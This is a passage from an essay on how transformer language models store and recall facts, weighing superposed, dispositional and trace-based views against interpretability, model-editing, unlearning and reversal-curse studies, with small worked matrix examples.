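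This problem affects brain research less, because researchers can start with the changes that learning makes. ICLR Blogposts describe an experiment in which researchers labelled the synapses that had grown stronger while an animal learned a movement. Shrinking those synapses disrupted the movement, but shrinking others did not. Panigrahi and colleagues, whose study ICLR Blogposts also discuss, did something similar with a language model. They compared the model before and after training on a task such as judging the sentiment of a text. Copying 0.01% of the weights from the trained version into the original gave it over 95% of the trained version's performance. Those weights are part of what learning changed, and they also enable the model to do the task. But they are a trace of a skill rather than a fact, and choosing them still required examples of the task.

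Direct access faces a further difficulty because W⁺, though a different matrix from W, matches it as closely as possible on the target inputs, and exactly in the two-fact example. Given the cue k₁, the trace of the first fact contributes (1, 0.6), and the whole layer also produces (1, 0.6). A later part of the network would therefore receive the same numbers whether it responded to the trace or to the layer's output. An experimenter can tell W⁺ from W by trying other cues, but a network answering one question has only the cue for that question.

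## The view that facts are stored on top of one another and have no separate traces

If every weight in a network helps to store many facts, which researchers call superposed storage, then perhaps no part of the network is the trace of any one fact, and a monitor would have nothing to detect. Philosophers reached this conclusion from very small networks, decades before transformers.

### Sixteen propositions in one small network

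Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, ask whether beliefs and memories, as ordinarily understood, could exist in a network that stores facts on top of one another. They argue that common sense treats beliefs as separate items, each with its own content and effects. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one did.

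The theory of direct access makes the same assumption. Koriat felt sure he knew a name, McKellar, but the letters that came to mind came from another name, Wason. Asking whether the trace of McKellar produced his feeling means asking which of two stored items had an effect.

Ramsey and colleagues built a network for which they think such questions have no answer. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and they trained it to classify 16 propositions as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). They stopped training when its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classified two new propositions correctly, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

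All 16 propositions pass through the same four hidden units, so many weights contribute to each answer and each weight contributes to many answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information about, say, cats' paws played a part when the network judged that dogs have fur. They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus one more, "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, and the researchers could not identify any part of the difference as the memory that fish have eggs. They also could not find anything shared by the two sets of weights that made both networks store "Dogs have fur".

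They claim that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs of the kind common sense describes, but they do not argue that it does work like this. The condition also requires that individual hidden units have no sensible interpretation. Transformers only partly meet this requirement, because some MLP cells respond to texts about television shows, and a few models have cells that respond to one person.

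Ramsey and colleagues consider the objection that a network might store its propositions separately in a way nobody has noticed. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, where casual inspection would not find them, but someone who knew the right addresses could still erase that sentence alone. They concede that a network might contain a similar hidden code and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they leave it to their critics to show that one is likely. The estimator that Kwon and colleagues derived is one of the most direct attempts to do so.

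### Can overlapping traces have separate effects?

The main reply is that the argument draws a conclusion about what a memory can cause from how it is stored, without enough support. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, grants that no separate part of the network stands for a single proposition. But this implies that the stored proposition has no effects of its own only if every cause must be a separate part, and Ramsey and colleagues never argue for that. Egan compares the stored proposition to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists can say that the gene causes the disease even if its chemical structure is an arbitrary collection from a biochemist's point of view.

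Egan also mentions a simple network, described by Forster and Saidel, in which storage is distributed but an experimenter can still add or delete a single item. She points out that Henry loses more than one belief. In her version he forgets that he unplugged the phone, so he has also forgotten that he unplugged something and that nobody can call him. If exactly one belief can't be removed even on the common-sense view, it would be unfair to require this of a network.

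I think this reply answers the claim that distributed memories cannot be causes, but it is less helpful for deciding what a particular memory caused. We can identify the sickle-cell gene because people with and without it differ in a regular way. To do the same for a fact in a network, we would need to compare the network with another that lacks only that fact, and more than one network may fit that description.

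Philosophers of human memory have had a similar argument. Andonovski's *Engrams as Mental Files* reports that Sutton and Perrin doubt whether superposed traces can link each memory to the one experience it came from, a link that many causal theories of remembering require. It also reports that De Brigard doubts whether traces carry content at all. Andonovski replies that a trace could be distributed across thousands of cells and still be discrete. A representation is local if a single element carries it, and discrete if the system can distinguish it from the others, as we can distinguish the letters of the alphabet.

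Andonovski thinks that human memory traces of past events probably have a stable index in the hippocampus and a distributed pattern in the cortex. In a transformer, an entity cell and the later layers it triggers would be a loose parallel. But his argument is about memory for events in one's own life. He takes no position on memory for facts, such as African capitals, which is closer to what a language model learns from thousands of texts.

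Robins, in *Memory Traces and Engrams*, warns against a different confusion, between memory traces and engrams. Philosophers posit memory traces as mental states that remembering requires, whereas neuroscientists look for engrams as the mechanism by which the brain retains information. Robins finds three concepts of the engram in current neuroscience and argues that only one matches the philosophers' trace. So part of a network may meet the neuroscientists' criteria for an engram without being a memory trace in the philosophers' sense.

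### A third fact in the small matrix

Adding a third fact to the two-fact example can show what happens when a layer stores more facts than its keys have dimensions. The first two keys are still k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the third is k₃ = (0, 1). To keep the answers distinct, the layer now has three outputs, and the facts have the values (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The same learning rule gives W = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8], [0, 1]].

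This matrix returns (1, 0.6, 0) for k₁, (0.6, 1, 0.8) for k₂ and (0, 0.8, 1) for k₃. The largest component of each output is still the correct answer for that cue, so the layer has stored all three facts.

Now try to extract the first fact. In Kwon's estimator, W⁺ is W multiplied by a filter, Σ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†. With k₁ as the target and both other keys as the reference:

- Σ⁺ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]
- Σ⁻ = [[0.36, 0.48], [0.48, 1.64]]
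- (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)† = [[0.82, −0.24], [−0.24, 0.68]]
- filter = [[0.82, −0.24], [0, 0]]

With only two keys, the filter passed all of k₁ and none of k₂. With three, it turns k₁ into 0.82k₁, k₂ into 0.30k₁ and k₃ into −0.24k₁. The supposed trace of the first fact therefore affects the answers to all three questions. If we subtract it from W, k₁ still produces (0.18, 0.108, 0), a scaled-down copy of the original response. The output for k₃, which previously contained none of the first answer, now contains 0.24 times that answer.

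A better estimator could not avoid this. Since k₁ = (k₂ − 0.8k₃)/0.6, any matrix that returns zero for both k₂ and k₃ must also return zero for k₁. A space with d dimensions holds at most d independent keys, and once the reference keys span the space, only the zero matrix returns zero for all of them. The filter therefore has to compromise, and Kwon and colleagues call it "soft".

If we take each fact in turn as the target, the filter passes 0.82 of the first key, 0.50 of the second and 0.68 of the third. These fractions add up to 2, the number of dimensions, and would still do so with a hundred keys in the plane. With n facts and d dimensions, the filter therefore passes d/n of the target on average. If a layer stored a million facts, each with one 4,096-dimensional key, the average would be about 0.4%.

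That figure is only illustrative. Kwon and colleagues erased a tenth of their fictitious material as a block, and a large group of related inputs may be easier to separate than a single fact. The calculation also treats one matrix by itself, leaving out the simple function inside an MLP layer that can suppress small numbers before they reach W₂. Still, the calculation explains why separation should become harder as a network learns more. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) finds the same obstacle to editing a model repeatedly. Each edit disturbs other facts by an amount that depends on how far their representations are from being at right angles, with no disturbance at perfect right angles. These disturbances build up until the model forgets things.

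The example is also relevant to the dispute between Egan and Ramsey's group, because it shows that a fact can have its own effect on the output without having its own part of the matrix. The layer answers all three questions correctly, but nobody can remove one answer without affecting the others.

### Tracing one fact through the layers

A real transformer has dozens of layers, and a fact could be spread across them as well as within one. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers a model needs to recall a given fact. They used two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, they chose 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly with a single token, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

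They first found the layer by which the model had processed the name enough to answer. They copied the activations at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer into all the higher layers at the same positions, so that those layers could not process the name further. The earliest layer for which the model still answered "German" was the end of the path.

They then tested which of the layers up to that point the model could do without. They fed the initial representation of "Angela Merkel" straight into a later layer and filled the skipped layers with activations from the prompt "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which has a different answer, so that those layers could pass on nothing about Merkel. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. They tried the longest jump first. In their illustration, a jump to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but a jump to layer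 4 keeps the answer "German", and from there the model can jump to layer 8. The layers that remain form what they call a minimal attribute-computation path.

A second search, which did not have to end where the first one did, found a different path that also gave the right answer in 80.1% of cases for LLaMA and 82.7% for Qwen.

| | LLaMA, main path | LLaMA, second path | Qwen, main path | Qwen, second path |
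|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average layer at which the path ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Average length, counting the initial representation as a step | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Answer lost if later layers get only the path's final state | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |
| Paths on which other positions must read the name before the end | 50.1% | 80.6% | 63.8% | 82.4% |

On average, the name needed no further processing after about the fifth layer in LLaMA and the eighth in Qwen, although some facts took 15 or 20 layers. Nearly all the paths involved several layers. The paper's title calls the process non-contiguous, which fits Qwen well, since 78.6% of its main paths skipped at least one layer. Only 33.1% did in LLaMA, and the rest used every layer up to the end.

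The last two rows of the table suggest that the fact doesn't simply accumulate at the name until it is complete. In more than 99% of cases, replacing the name's activations after the end of the main path with another name's stopped the model from giving the answer, so the final state is needed. But that state was often not enough by itself, because other positions in the sentence had already used earlier states. Hochman and colleagues call it unexpected that about 15% of paths needed correct information about the name to pass to other positions at the first layer, when the model has presumably not looked anything up yet.

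They also joined the early part of a main path to the later part of a second path. At least one such combination worked for about a third of the prompts (35.4% in LLaMA and 32.8% in Qwen). So the layers do not form two fixed sequences, and one layer in a main path may do what several layers do in another path.

They conclude that knowledge is stored across multiple layers, but their experiment is better evidence about computation than about storage. They acknowledge that a necessary layer may extract part of the attribute from the weights, prepare the name so that a later layer can extract it, or put an extracted attribute into a usable form. Only a layer that extracts something has to store any of the fact. The method also leaves the layers running normally at the end of the sentence, so some of the fact could come from there.

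The evidence for redundancy is also limited. Two paths count as separate if they differ at all, so they may share layers. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses these deeper paths in normal runs or whether they are remnants of training that only an experimenter can activate. When they repeated the search without the misleading activations from another name, the main paths hardly changed, but the second paths ended about three or four layers later. But their search tried only a few of the possible combinations, so there may be many more paths than they found.

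### Editing a fact in the wrong place

If a fact had one location, that location should be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could already complete. They located each fact by restoring activations, then wrote a false fact into one layer at a time, using Meng and colleagues' methods for both steps.

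Where a fact appeared to be stored did not predict where the edit worked. At layer 6, the layer usually edited, editing was slightly less successful for facts that seemed to be stored there (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the fact's measured location raised this to only 94.8%.

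These percentages need careful interpretation because there was little variation for a fact's location to explain. Editing succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last, with average scores above 96% of the maximum. That success is still notable, since many facts seemed to be stored in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet the researchers could rewrite them by editing other layers.

One interpretation is that the fact has no location. Another is that the edit leaves the old trace in place and adds a new response that overrides it. Hochman and colleagues favour something like this, suggesting that an edit works at any stage the name must pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there. Restoring activations may also be a poor way to find storage, since it shows where information about the answer is present during a run, which may be some distance from the weights that supplied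 it.

If the second interpretation is right and the old trace is still in the weights after an edit, a monitor that produced the feeling of knowing by detecting that trace would keep responding to "German" after the model had started to answer "French".

### Swapping in the weights that learning changed

The cleanest way to find what learning changed in a network is to compare the network before and after it learns. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, trained four language models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in which films. They then ran sentences through the models, choosing for each token whether to use the old or new weights. For example, they could use the new weights only for the first actor's name and the old weights for the rest of the sentence. Unlike copying activations, this does not overwrite what the model has already computed.

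When the models used the new weights only at the first actor's name and the last token before the answer, they did nearly as well as when they used them throughout. Nief and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five predictions. When the models used the new weights everywhere except those two places, they did almost no better than before training. In some cases, using the new weights at one of the two places was enough. The model could add the new information to its representation of the name while reading it, or retrieve the information just before answering, even if that representation contained nothing new. The second route was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

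The same weights process every position in a sentence, so knowing which position matters doesn't show where in the weights a fact is stored. For the second route, Nief and colleagues therefore also tested which matrices mattered. To separate learning a fact from learning the form of such sentences, they used a known weakness of language models. A model trained on "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage" doesn't thereby learn to complete the sentence that starts with Cage. They trained one version of each model on both directions and another on only one, then moved matrices from the first version to the second. In Gemma and Llama 3, moving the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network and the matrix that combines the outputs of the attention heads there transferred most of the ability that the second version lacked.

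The facts in this experiment came from a few sentence templates, and extra training may store facts differently from a model's original training. When the researchers instead used twenty Wikipedia articles about recent films, each route alone was weaker, but the two together still came close to the fully trained model.

By now the list of places where a fact might be is long:

| Source | What the researchers did | Where the fact seemed to be |
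|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | restored activations, then rewrote a matrix | MLP layers in the middle of the network |
| Kwon and colleagues | subtracted an estimated trace | matrices for attention's queries and keys, and the MLP gate |
| Yona and colleagues | suppressed or activated one cell | usually the first few layers (access to a subject, not a fact) |
| Hochman and colleagues | skipped layers at the name | several early layers, often with a deeper alternative |
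| Nief and colleagues | swapped in weights changed by learning | the name, and the last layers before the answer |

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on random facts linking made-up subjects to attributes. Each subject's input embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, came to be roughly a sum of its attributes, one for each relation. The MLP layer only selected the requested attribute and did not store the facts. When the researchers gave the subjects new embeddings that encoded different facts, the same MLP layer handled them without further training. In these models, the facts about one subject lie on top of one another, but each subject has its own embedding, so facts can overlap a great deal without every weight serving every fact. It is unclear how far this applies to large models, where a name often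 takes several tokens and the sum could form only in a middle layer.

Some of this disagreement arises because finding where a fact can be written or reached is different from finding where it is stored. The models also differ in age and size. But the methods' results differ too much for anyone to identify a set of weights as the trace of Merkel's mother tongue.

### No trace, or a scattered one?

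Ramsey and colleagues seem to be right that, for most facts, no part of the weights belongs to one fact alone, but a fact can still have a trace. The lasting change that makes recall possible can be scattered, exist in more than one version, and share its weights with other facts. The experiment by Nief and colleagues shows that learning leaves such a change and that putting it back restores recall, though they swapped in the changes from learning a thousand facts at once. The evidence therefore fits a spread-out, redundant trace better than it fits no trace at all.

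Only Clouseau's problem remains of the original argument. Suppose a model produces some signal that it knows Merkel's mother tongue. Whether the trace caused the signal depends on whether the signal would disappear in the same network without that fact. But more than one network could fit that description. It could be one retrained from the start on texts that never mention her language, as Ramsey's first network lacked "Fish have eggs". It could also be the present network minus Kwon's W⁺, or minus whatever learning the fact added. These networks can differ, and in the small matrix they leave different fragments behind. If the signal disappeared in all of them, we could reasonably say that it depends on the trace. If it disappeared in only some, there might be no further fact about what caused it.

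Redundancy makes the test harder still. If an experimenter damages the main path for recalling a fact, a signal that draws only on the early layers could disappear while the model still gives the right answer through a deeper path. The signal's absence would then wrongly suggest that the model cannot recall the fact. This mismatch would not show that the signal was independent of the trace, because the signal might have been detecting one of several parts of the trace.

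## The view that a trace is only the capacity to recall when cued

Perhaps a model has stored Angela Merkel's mother tongue in its weights only in the sense that it would produce "German" if given a suitable cue, such as a question or the first half of the right sentence. Philosophers call a property of this kind a disposition. Fragility is another example. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, and its fragility is not a separate part inside it.

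On this view, no part of the weights has to be the trace, so it doesn't matter that facts overlap in the same weights or that a model can reach one fact by several paths. The dispute about direct access also seems to disappear, because "direct" and "cue-based" would no longer be rival explanations. If the trace is only the capacity to retrieve, Hart's monitor has nothing to detect apart from retrieval, and every judgment of knowing must rest on what a cue produces.

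On this view, we could still ask whether a judgment of knowing varies with the capacity to recall, so that a model gives a weaker signal of knowing when it can't produce "German" than when it can. But Hart's claim that the judgment needs no retrieval would no longer apply.

### Remembering with little or nothing stored

Nobody seems to have defended this view for transformers in these terms, but most of it appears in work on human memory. Koriat concluded from his experiments that people have no access to their memories beyond what they can retrieve. His claim is about access, and his model still contains stored memories that vary in strength. The dispositional view goes further and holds that once we have listed what a system would retrieve under each cue, there is nothing more to say about what it has stored.

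Andonovski cites two philosophers who doubt that remembering needs stored content. Werning proposes a minimal trace, which helps to cause recall without containing what the person recalls. Michaelian argues that memory can accurately represent a past event without using information from the person's own experience of it. Both write about memory for events in a person's life, so applying their ideas to memory for facts is an extension.

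Martin and Deutscher took the opposite position in 1966. As Andonovski explains, they held that remembering an event requires a stored representation that the original experience produced, that has lasted more or less unaltered, and that helps to cause the present memory. To see why one might require this, suppose a man learns that Merkel's mother tongue is German, tells a friend, forgets it completely, and then hears it again from the friend. His answer now depends on his original learning, but only through the friend, so he isn't remembering it from then. The capacity to answer doesn't distinguish him from someone who never forgot, but a trace that lasted in memory the whole time would.

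A language model has usually read about Merkel thousands of times, so it has no single experience to preserve. But Martin and Deutscher's main requirement still makes sense for it. Something has to last from training until the question is asked and carry the content that Merkel's language is German.

Neuroscientists are somewhere in between. O'Sullivan (2025), in *Engrams reconsidered*, lists their four working criteria for an engram: learning produces it and it persists; an experimenter or a cue can reactivate it; it preserves content from learning to retrieval; and it lies dormant in the meantime. On this account an engram is a physical condition for a memory to emerge, not a memory itself. A disposition can also persist, lie dormant and respond to a cue, so the disagreement is about the preserved content. O'Sullivan complains that neuroscience has no theory of what it is for a brain to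 store information.

The comparison to glass has a further problem. Glass breaks because of its molecular structure, and someone who understood that structure could tell that a glass was fragile without striking it. Similarly, a model's capacity to answer "German" must have some basis in its weights. Even if "stored" means only "would be recalled", a monitor might respond to that basis without recalling anything. So the dispute about direct access disappears only if the separate responses have no common basis.

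### One cause behind many answers

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge to describe what such a basis would be like. Two hypothetical networks complete sentences about sights in Paris and Berlin. Both answer "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is the main tourist attraction in" and after "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". The first network has memorised every sentence separately. In the second, one internal process contributes to all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, and another to all the answers about the Brandenburg Gate.

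The two networks respond identically to these sentences, but on Davies's account only the second has tacit knowledge. He calls the shared process a causal common factor. Interfering with one internal component changes a single answer in the first network but all the answers about the Eiffel Tower in the second, so an experimenter can tell the networks apart.

Davies denied that networks with distributed representations could meet his conditions. He required all the inputs about one thing to share an identical feature that leads them to the common process, but these networks represent "coffee" a little differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding thinks it is enough for similar inputs to have representations that lie close together, as they do in a transformer. Her evidence for common factors is that the edits by Meng and colleagues carried over from one wording to others.

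She calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Hase and colleagues could edit facts equally well in layers that did not seem to store them. Hochman and colleagues also suggest that an edit works at any stage the name must pass through. If so, the edit would carry over to other wordings simply because they contain the same name.

If transformers do have common factors, a list of dispositions doesn't explain why certain answers are kept or lost together. But a common factor need not carry the kind of content Martin and Deutscher wanted. Neither Davies nor Budding requires that anyone be able to say what the factor means.

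### Facts that only some cues bring back

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) report in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that language models commonly store facts they don't recall, which sounds like a contradiction if storing a fact just is being able to recall it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped to form the Scottish band Love and Money.

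To test whether a model had encoded this fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before Paterson's name, and had it either continue the passage or answer a question about the missing name. To test recall, they asked four short questions without the passage. Two were direct, asking for the bassist, and two were reverse, asking which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again.

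Each model answered every question eight times. Its score on a question is the share of correct answers, excluding answers that were only partly right or impossible to grade. The model counts as having encoded a fact if it scores above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks with the passage, and as knowing the fact if it scores above 0.5 on all four short questions. Calderon and colleagues then repeated the short questions with "thinking", in which the model writes intermediate text before it answers.

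The table gives percentages of all facts, except in the last column. That column is calculated from the others and shows how many of the encoded facts that a model failed to recall directly were recalled with thinking.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Share recovered by thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 58 |
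| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 73.2 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 64 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.8 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 | 52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.8 | 41.1 | 14.6 | 28.1 | 34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 21 |
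| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 4 |

The strongest models had encoded nearly all the facts, but direct recall failed for more than a quarter of them. Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. But it directly recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

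Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success out of two but as recalled only after four out of four. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts counting only the direct questions, but about 65% counting all four.

The test for encoding is itself a test of recall with a much richer cue. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as not encoded if neither task with the passage elicited it. "Encoded but not recalled" therefore means that the model could recall the fact from the passage but not from all of the questions. This is compatible with the dispositional view, because the model could still recall each of these facts when given some cue.

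Thinking also fits the view fairly well, because the text a model writes becomes part of its input. Asked where Oasis played their first show, a model might write about the band's early days in Manchester, which could cue the name of the club. Calderon and colleagues considered two other explanations. The first is that thinking produces more varied guesses, but the models trained to think became more consistent in their correct answers. The Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, became less consistent. The second is that the models work out the answers from other facts. Calderon and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think it less likely, because the questions need no chain of reasoning and thinking recovered fewer than 20% of the facts that the models trained to think had not encoded.

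They also cite concurrent work by Gekhman and colleagues, who found that thinking helps partly by priming and partly by giving the model more computation. The second effect is harder to describe as cueing, since the extra text need not be related to the answer.

In a few cases, a model reached the right answer by thinking although it had not encoded the fact. This happened for 3.2% of the facts with GPT-5 mini and for fewer with the other models. Unless the encoding test missed these facts, these cases are the closest parallel here to what Michaelian describes, an accurate answer produced without a trace of the thing itself.

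Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. One would expect this if a common factor lay behind the different wordings, but only an intervention could confirm that.

### Alice's husband and Bob's wife

Reversing the direction of a question can matter much more than rewording it. A model that has learned "Alice's husband is Bob" often fails to answer "Who is Bob's wife?", a failure known as the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on the statement about Alice directly strengthens the prediction of "Bob" from "Alice", but not of "Alice" from "Bob".

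Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that this happens in a one-layer transformer with fixed attention. Everything such a model learns is in one matrix, with a column for each input and a row for each possible answer. Given a name and a relation, the model averages their two columns to get a score for each answer. Learning that Alice's husband is Bob raises the entry in Alice's column and Bob's row. Answering the reverse question, who Bob's wife is, requires a high entry in Bob's column and Alice's row. Ma and colleagues show that after training on forward facts alone, the right wife scores exactly the same as every other candidate wife.

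They then add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which say nothing about who is married to whom. With these sentences, the right wife gets the highest score. A simplified version, leaving out the relations, shows why. Put the inputs Alice and Bob in the columns and the answers Alice and Bob in the rows:

M = [[1, x], [1, 1]]

The three 1s are the links the model has learned, from Alice to Alice, Alice to Bob, and Bob to Bob. The unknown x is the reverse link, from Bob to Alice. In this setting gradient descent favours matrices with a small nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The norm tends to be small when a few patterns account for all the entries. For this matrix, it is √5 ≈ 2.24 when x = 0 and reaches its minimum, 2, when x = 1. So the lowest-norm way to store the three learned links also creates the reverse one.

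The proof assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", so the model already has the information that the relations are inverses. In a real model with a billion weights, the extra sentences raised success on reverse questions from almost zero to 50%.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied a different remedy, in which words in the training text are hidden and the model learns to fill them in. On facts about fictional celebrities, a Gemma model with ordinary training got almost no reverse questions right. The same kind of model reached 45.0% when it was also trained on copies of the text with words hidden, and BERT, an older model built to fill in hidden words, reached 86.4%. But accuracy fell to zero if the training never made the model predict the name that comes first in the sentence, which is the one a reverse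 question asks for.

They then asked whether the models that succeeded had stored one fact or two. The activations from which a model predicts the second name were far from those from which it predicts the first, and a simple classifier could not identify a consistent step from a fact to its reverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions separately, though they acknowledge that their classifier could have missed a more complicated, nonlinear connection. Their evidence is weaker than the result about training, because the two sets of activations lead to different answers and would differ somewhat even if they drew on a single stored fact.

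Calderon and colleagues instead conclude that models with the reversal curse have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one. When the models they tested could choose from four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. But the options include the answer, so a model given "Love and Money" as an option can recall the band's bassist in the forward direction and match the name to the question. Thinking might help in a similar way, by letting the model propose bands and check each one. For GPT-5, thinking reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from nine percentage points to two.

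Without answer options or thinking, GPT-5 also answered 74% of the reverse questions about encoded facts, far more than the models trained on invented facts in one direction. This is probably because its training text states many Wikipedia facts in both orders.

If learning stored the fact that Alice and Bob are married in a form the model could use starting from either name, the model should not need separate training to answer the reverse question. In these experiments, what the model learns is tied to the direction in which it was trained. This favours the dispositional view over Martin and Deutscher's, or at least limits how many questions a common factor can help answer.

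### Bringing back an erased fact

Weights could hold a fact that no input can bring out. We can show this with the earlier two-fact matrix, W = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]], by adding one more weight to the network, a gate g that multiplies the whole output of W. While g = 1, nothing changes, and the cue for the second fact, k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), still produces (0.6, 1), in which the second fact's answer is the larger number.

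Now suppose someone makes the network "unlearn" both facts by setting g to 0. Every cue then produces (0, 0), so the network has no disposition to recall either fact, but W is unchanged. If we retrain the network on the first fact alone, the first step of gradient descent can change only g, because changing W has no effect on the output while g = 0. If training continued to adjust only g, g would settle at about 0.74, and k₂ would then produce (0.44, 0.74), so the second fact would return without any retraining on it.

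If the unlearning had instead set W to zero and left the gate open, retraining on the first fact would give W = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], and k₂ would produce (0.6, 0), which is the first fact's answer.

The same comparison can separate blocking from erasure in a real model. An experimenter makes the model unlearn a set of facts, retrains it briefly on some of them, and asks about others that it couldn't infer from those. If the others return, the unlearning had blocked them without removing them. A fact that returns after retraining on that same fact is weaker evidence, because the retraining supplies the answer. The scores that Kwon and colleagues used to compare erasure methods don't distinguish blocking from erasure, because a model that reproduces almost none of the erased text may still reproduce it after brief retraining.

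Neuroscientists such as O'Sullivan also distinguish between erasing a memory and losing access to it. Andonovski mentions experiments in which researchers artificially brought back memories that had become inaccessible, and says many scientists think only stored information can explain such results.

### Which cues count

A defender of the dispositional view could reply that the network with the closed gate still has a disposition to recall the second fact after retraining on the first. But if any change to the weights counts as a cue, a blank network has stored every fact, since it would recall any of them with enough training.

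The cue must therefore not supply the answer. A reasonable rule is that a cue counts if it makes the model answer correctly but would not do so for a similar model that never learned the fact. Under this rule, retraining on the first fact counts as a cue for the second, because it fails in the network whose W was set to zero, but retraining on the second fact itself does not count. A list of options counts only to the extent that the model does better with it than by guessing.

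The passages in the test for encoding are harder to judge. They average 116 words and might give away some answers, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a model could guess. The smallest Gemma model was given the same passages and had encoded only 14.3% of the facts, so the passages alone don't reveal most of the answers. But a small model is worse at using a passage. A better comparison would be a model as large as the one being tested, trained on everything except these facts.

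Once the rule admits the passages and some kinds of retraining, the dispositional view comes close to the view it was meant to replace. GPT-5 has about 62% of the facts if we count only those it recalls from all four short questions, and 95% if we count those it recalls from a passage, but its weights are the same in both cases. If a trace is a lasting change left by learning, its existence can't depend on which questions we choose. The trace is better defined as whatever in the weights lets the model recall the fact from some legitimate cue. The dispositional view is still right that this trace may work for only some cues, and perhaps in only one direction.

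This makes the dispute about direct access substantive again. Suppose a model has learned that Alice's husband is Bob, in that direction only, and has to judge whether it knows who Bob's wife is. It can't recall her name, but it could pick Alice from a list by checking which of the women has a husband called Bob. If the model could detect the stored link, it should have a feeling of knowing, and a recognition test would confirm it, as in Hart's experiments. If its judgment depends on what the question retrieves, the feeling should be no stronger than it is for an equally familiar man whose wife the model has never read about.

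Direct access of this kind is impossible in the one-layer model of Ma and colleagues. The link is in Alice's column, which the model never uses when a question mentions only Bob, so no signal computed from the question could reflect the link. In a larger model, the name "Bob" passes through many layers before the answer, and comparing the two men would show whether any of those layers produces such a signal.

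## The view that a network can sense a stored match without recalling the answer

People often recognise a face without being able to recall the person's name or where they met. On one view, this kind of recognition is the only form of direct access left when all of a network's facts share the same weights. The network can use those weights to compute the stored content, such as the name, or to compute a match strength, a single number that measures how well the input fits what the network has stored. A judgment based on match strength would be direct in the sense that the network could make it without producing an answer.

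The view comes from models of human memory, and applying it to transformers extends it. But theorists designed several of these models for superposed storage, in which memories lie on top of one another, so such storage is no obstacle to the view.

### Comparing a cue with everything in memory

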